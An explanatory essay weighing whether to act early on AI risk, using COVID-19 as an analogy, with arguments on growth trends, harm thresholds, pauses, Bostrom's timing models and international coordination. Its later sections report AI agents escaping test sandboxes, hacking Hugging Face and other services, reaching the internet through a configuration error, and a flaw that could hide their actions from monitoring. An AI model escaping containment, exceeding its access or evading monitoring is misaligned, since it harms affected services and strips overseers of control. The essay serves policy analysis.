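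Krakovna argued that governments had all of these advantages with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. They had experience of SARS, but the new virus also spread from people without symptoms, so the old lessons did not carry over. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to stock protective equipment or expand testing. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu. Anyone who wanted to respond in time had to act before there was a consensus and risk looking hysterical, while those who dismissed the danger looked prudent. She expected the same to happen with AI, though she called her post fairly speculative. A reviewer later commented on the post that governments had reacted faster to the Omicron variant, which suggests that they can improve with practice.

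In a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, instead used the comparison to criticize how people read trends. He argued that commentators who saw AI models make mistakes and concluded that the models would never do a job well were like those in early 2020 who saw few COVID-19 cases and ignored how fast the number was doubling. He extended METR's trend and predicted that models would be able to work alone for eight hours by mid-2026. On METR's measure this happened early, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026.

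That month the comparison reached a much larger audience through *Something big is happening in AI*, an essay by Matt Shumer (2026), who runs an AI start-up. Shumer asked readers to think back to February 2020, when hardly anyone was worried about Covid, and said that AI was at the same stage of something much bigger. He advised them to pay for the best models, practise with them for an hour a day and build up some savings, much as households might stock up before a pandemic. He did not ask anyone to slow AI down, which would have been the equivalent of calling for a lockdown.

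None of the three makes a complete argument for acting at once, but their essays contain most of one. The argument needs four premises: that AI capability will keep growing while people wait, that harm rises with capability, that a later response achieves less, and that the burden of acting early is small compared with the harm it prevents.

### Will growth level off?

John Coogan, who presents a technology show, replied to Shumer in *AI Is Not Covid* that infections followed a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and flattens as the virus runs out of people to infect. He accepts that AI is growing exponentially now and could in principle keep growing for a very long time. But he expects its effects on ordinary life to come as a series of logistic curves, with bottlenecks that give people time to adjust.

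The blogger Scott Alexander answers the general form of this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve). He agrees that all exponential growth ends, but observes that forecasters tend to predict the end far too soon. For years, official forecasts of solar power predicted that installations would level off, but they kept growing at the same rate. In early 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and predicted a plateau. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the preprint appeared, and these stayed on the exponential trend, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026). This refuted the predicted date of the plateau, but a later plateau is still possible.

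Alexander recommends Lindy's law for people who have no idea what drives a trend. This rule of thumb says that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If it has lasted *a* years, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more is *a*/(*a* + *t*). He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so *a* is 7. By this rule, the trend has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22 per cent chance of ending within two.

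The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. The four-month doubling time describes only the period since the start of 2024, about two years and four months before Alexander wrote in May 2026. Given that history, the rule gives a 46 per cent chance that growth at this speed ends within two years. If it lasted another seven years, the time horizon would double 21 more times, from about a working week to roughly 40,000 years of one person's work. It is hard to say what a time horizon that long would mean, so the rule is probably a poor guide to this measure over seven years.

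It is better to look at what drives the growth. In a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said he expects appreciable slowing from 2027. He argues that much recent progress came from rapid increases in computing power, and that companies cannot keep increasing it at the same rate. Alexander reports that forecasters who model the construction of data centres think the current rate can continue for another few years. Both views allow for a slowdown before the end of the decade.

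The argument about delay only requires growth to continue during the delay. A slowdown in 2028 would not help a government that delays for three months in 2026. Even if the trend began as recently as 2024, Lindy's law implies only about a 3 per cent chance that it will end within a month, compared with 30 per cent within a year. The possibility that growth will level off in an S-curve is therefore a weak reason to put off a decision for a few weeks, but it matters much more for a policy that will take years to have any effect.

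### Gradual harm and harm at a threshold

In an outbreak, twice as many infections mean about twice as many deaths. Some harm from AI might grow in a similar way. For example, if better models let criminals break into more computers, each improvement would lead to a little more damage. If that damage were proportional to the time horizon, and the time horizon doubled every four months, a week's delay would add about 4 per cent to the damage. But nobody has shown that any harm from AI is proportional to the time horizon.

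Other kinds of harm may appear only above a certain level of capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on the most advanced AI, argue this in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon.

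If they are right, AI is more like an asteroid with an unknown date of impact than like an epidemic. Delay would do no harm as long as the response still came in time, but if the response came too late, all the harm from delay might come at once.

Faster growth makes each week of delay riskier. Suppose the dangerous level is between three and nine doublings of the time horizon away, with every point in that range equally likely, and the response takes a year to prepare. If the time horizon doubles every four months, models will reach the dangerous level in one to three years. A response started today will be ready in time, but each week of delay adds about 1 percentage point to the chance that it comes too late. If the doubling time is seven months, models will reach that level in 21 months to just over five years. The government can then wait nine months without any risk of being late, and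 each week after that adds about half a percentage point.

Faster growth brings the deadline closer and makes it more likely to fall in any given week, but it does not multiply the harm. The calculation is the same as for a launch window, except that astronomers can work out when a launch window closes, while nobody knows how capable an AI must be before it is dangerous in this way. The range of three to nine doublings is only an illustration, and researchers disagree about whether there is a threshold at all.

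More observation may not show in time whether AI is a threat. A few more weeks of tracking usually settles that question for an asteroid, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect warning signs from AI to stay ambiguous, because weak models fail in harmless ways. They write that when a model tries a little harder to escape its developers' control, it will no longer be news. They also doubt that a clear disaster would lead to the right response. COVID-19 drew worldwide attention to dangerous research on viruses, yet by their account such research was continuing largely unrestricted in August 2025.

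### Does slow adoption keep the harm small?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the link between capability and harm in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI affects the world only as people use it, and that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, a model's time horizon could double several times while its effects on most workplaces barely changed, and both gradual and sudden harm would be easier to anticipate.

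Coogan similarly argues that patients will still want a human surgeon and that parents will not hand their children over to a robot teacher. He thinks people whose jobs are far removed from software have no reason to change course drastically yet.

This is a good reply to Shumer, whose essay is mostly about jobs. It does not work as well for harm that needs no customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. The hospitals and schools that had yet to adopt AI were no protection, because the harm came from models that their own developer was testing. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes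 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). (An *agent* is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs.)

Those incidents were still far from a catastrophe. They show that serious harm can occur before adoption, but not how bad it could become.

### Does a later response achieve less?

Laws take a long time to pass, and AI models change in the meantime. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. By the time legislators finish rules designed for today's models, few people will still be using those models. Withdrawing a model also becomes harder once businesses have built it into their products and many people depend on it.

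On the other hand, a response can come too early to achieve much. In March 2023, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei did not sign, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes him explaining that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. GPT-4's time horizon was about three and a half minutes. If researchers had paused then to study how an AI deceives people or escapes control, they would have had very little evidence to work with.

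He thinks this has changed. Current models, he writes, are an almost endless "gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Better models can also do some of the safety research themselves. So a month of research in 2026 may reduce the risk more than a month of research in 2023 would have.

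In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to progress fastest after companies have built a model capable enough to be dangerous but before they release it widely, because researchers can't test such a model until it exists. He thinks this rapid progress would last for weeks or months, followed by slower gains for perhaps another year. He therefore recommends moving quickly until such a model is built, then pausing before its wide release.

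This is the same problem as with the lockdown that can last only twenty days. If companies and governments will tolerate only one short pause, starting too soon wastes it. Bostrom adds that a seemingly pointless pause would make people less willing to accept another when it was needed.

But a company that plans to pause at the last moment has to know when that is. If the dangerous level is unknown and warning signs are unclear, the company could pass it before deciding to stop. The plan also assumes that a short pause is enough. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, does not believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with help from AI. He says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. If he is right, there is no point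 in saving a short pause for the ideal moment.

Much depends, then, on how much safety research can be done without the dangerous model, and nobody has measured this. The case for early preparation holds either way, because a company cannot pause at the right moment if nobody outside it can check what its models can do, and outside evaluators need time to get access and learn how its systems work. Krakovna criticized governments for a similar lack of preparation in 2020, when they had a month to buy masks and build testing capacity and did neither.

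### What early action costs

Preparing takes fairly little effort or money, but slowing AI down may deprive people of its benefits. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right* (2026), Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who work on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accuse Shumer of spreading fear that leads legislators to restrict a useful technology. They mention a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's fatal illness and find experts who could treat him, and a hospital system that uses AI to pick out urgent messages from thousands of patients. These examples show that slowing AI down would do some harm, but they don't show how much. Chilson and Frazier also think people's panicked behaviour was badly judged even for an actual pandemic.

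Bostrom tries to calculate how many lives would be lost by delaying superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and he argues that a superintelligence could find cures for nearly all of these causes of death. If so, a week's delay in building it would mean about 1.2 million deaths that it could have prevented. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to risk an operation.

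His simplest model compares never building superintelligence with building it now. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building it raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately. That is true for any x below 97 per cent.

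A second model asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let p₀ be the risk now, and suppose it shrinks at a rate s. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the chance with it (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

t = (1/s) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if that comes out negative. In plain terms, it is worth waiting another year if the research done in that year cuts the risk by more than the share of people who would die in the meantime. The table applies the formula to a few cases.

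| Risk of killing everyone if launched now | Best wait if research cuts the risk by 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is most worthwhile when the risk is high and research makes steady but slow progress. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast. If progress is very slow and the risk is modest, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. Bostrom's more complex models allow for people who care more about the near future or dislike gambling with their lives. These preferences mostly lengthen the wait without changing the general pattern.

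However, the formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 per cent of the world's 8 billion. The formula assumes 2.5 per cent because it treats everyone as equally likely to die in any year, regardless of age. With the real figure, the best wait for a 20 per cent risk that halves every year is more than four years rather than 2.6.

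Bostrom's critics object more to what the calculation leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström points out that Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today, although human extinction would also prevent every future generation. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed in 2030 in exchange for living to a thousand. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom does not mention.

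Bostrom anticipated some of this. He says he left future generations for later work, and that his models do not support any particular policy by themselves. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. In the paper's LessWrong discussion, one participant concedes in a reply that people care about more than their own years of life. Parents, for example, may want a later launch for their children's sake, but the participant adds that people might want an earlier one for the sake of their own parents.

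Häggström's objection about future generations is very hard to answer within Bostrom's framework. If they count as much as people alive today, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify waiting decades. Still, Bostrom identifies a real difference between AI and the epidemic. An earlier lockdown in March 2020 would have brought forward disruption that the country was going to face anyway, and probably reduced it. A pause in AI development postpones benefits that may be very large, and if the danger turns out to be small, people whom those benefits could have saved will have died needlessly.

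Each day of waiting to lock down was worse than the last because infections were growing, while the loss that Bostrom counts is about the same every day.

### A virus spreads without help

Infections keep growing if everyone does nothing, whereas AI models improve only because companies train new ones. In 2026, two of those companies showed that they could stop doing so.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it collected more evidence that its safeguards worked. Smaller runs continued. That August, OpenAI said the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic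 announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it resumed 11 days after the pause began.

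At a four-month doubling time, the time horizon grows by about 6 per cent in 11 days and 8 per cent in two weeks. The pauses made much less difference than that to AI as a whole, because they were partial and other companies kept working. Unlike a lockdown, which reduces contacts for as long as it lasts, a pause in training reduces the risk only if somebody uses it to fix something, so the main value of these pauses was in what OpenAI did with the time.

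A pause in AI training can also lead to a rebound. Bostrom warns that if computers and methods keep improving during the pause, companies may catch up quickly when they resume training, and the sudden jump could be more dangerous than steady progress. If they caught up completely, the pause would have delayed the dangerous models by less than its own length.

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow down, but not to stop training, so that safety work could keep up. Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make models pursue the goals that people intend. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working permanently inside each company, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian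 countries.

The closer models are to the critical level, the more development would have to slow to gain an extra year. If models would reach that level in a year at the current pace, gaining one extra year means halving the pace, so that the time horizon doubles every eight months instead of every four. Gaining two extra years means slowing the doubling to every twelve months. If the critical level is four years away, an extra year requires only a 20 per cent cut in the pace. Amodei's proposal is therefore much easier to carry out if the danger is less urgent than he thinks.

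### One company can stop, but can all of them?

No company can halt AI progress by halting only its own training. According to Bostrom, it is unclear who is ahead, and any lead is a few months. A company that pauses for longer than its lead falls behind, and the most capable models then come from a competitor that may be less careful. If every company reasons this way, AI capability will keep growing even though all of them would prefer to slow down.

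Agreement looked possible for a time. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's essay, and Altman promised to let in outside evaluators too. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that an agreement would be easier because two American companies dominate the most advanced AI. But he reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The newspaper had some reason to say so, since Amodei also wanted tighter limits on the advanced chips that China can buy.

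In March 2020, each country could protect itself to some extent, whatever its neighbours did. New Zealand kept the virus out while it spread freely elsewhere. A country that stops developing AI gets no such protection from dangerous models built abroad, so it has less reason to act alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and he proposes principles for legislation. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

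Lifland replied the next day that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume at the slowest pace that kept it ahead. He and Amodei agree that time is valuable but disagree about how much is needed. Lifland thinks that safety requires many more years than the American lead over China can provide, and that an international agreement is therefore probably unavoidable.

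### When AI does the research

An outbreak grows exponentially because each infection causes others. AI capability can grow exponentially without this kind of feedback if companies keep spending more on computers and researchers. Amodei changed his mind in September partly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors. If that speeds up research, growth in AI capability will cause further growth, as it does in an outbreak.

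There is some evidence for this at Anthropic. The company said in September that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and a share of the work does not measure progress, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. METR has estimated that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of the company's own models. This estimate is more relevant but very uncertain.

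A loop of this kind shortens the doubling time. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Six doublings then take 19 months instead of 24, and twelve take 29 months instead of 48. By that point the time horizon would be growing by 2 per cent a day, up from 0.6 per cent at the start. That is only about a tenth of the rate at which cases grew in England in March 2020, but a government that had planned on four years for those twelve doublings would have less than two and a half.

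Even so, research by AI runs on computers that belong to companies, whose managers can turn it off. They would lose that ability if AI agents could keep themselves running elsewhere. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months, sufficiently powerful agents with harmful goals might be able to create lasting *botnets* (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

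The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its main safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Pausing training would not stop agents that had already escaped to hijacked computers. If those agents could also copy themselves to other computers, their numbers could grow much as infections do, and every day of delay in finding them would leave more to remove.
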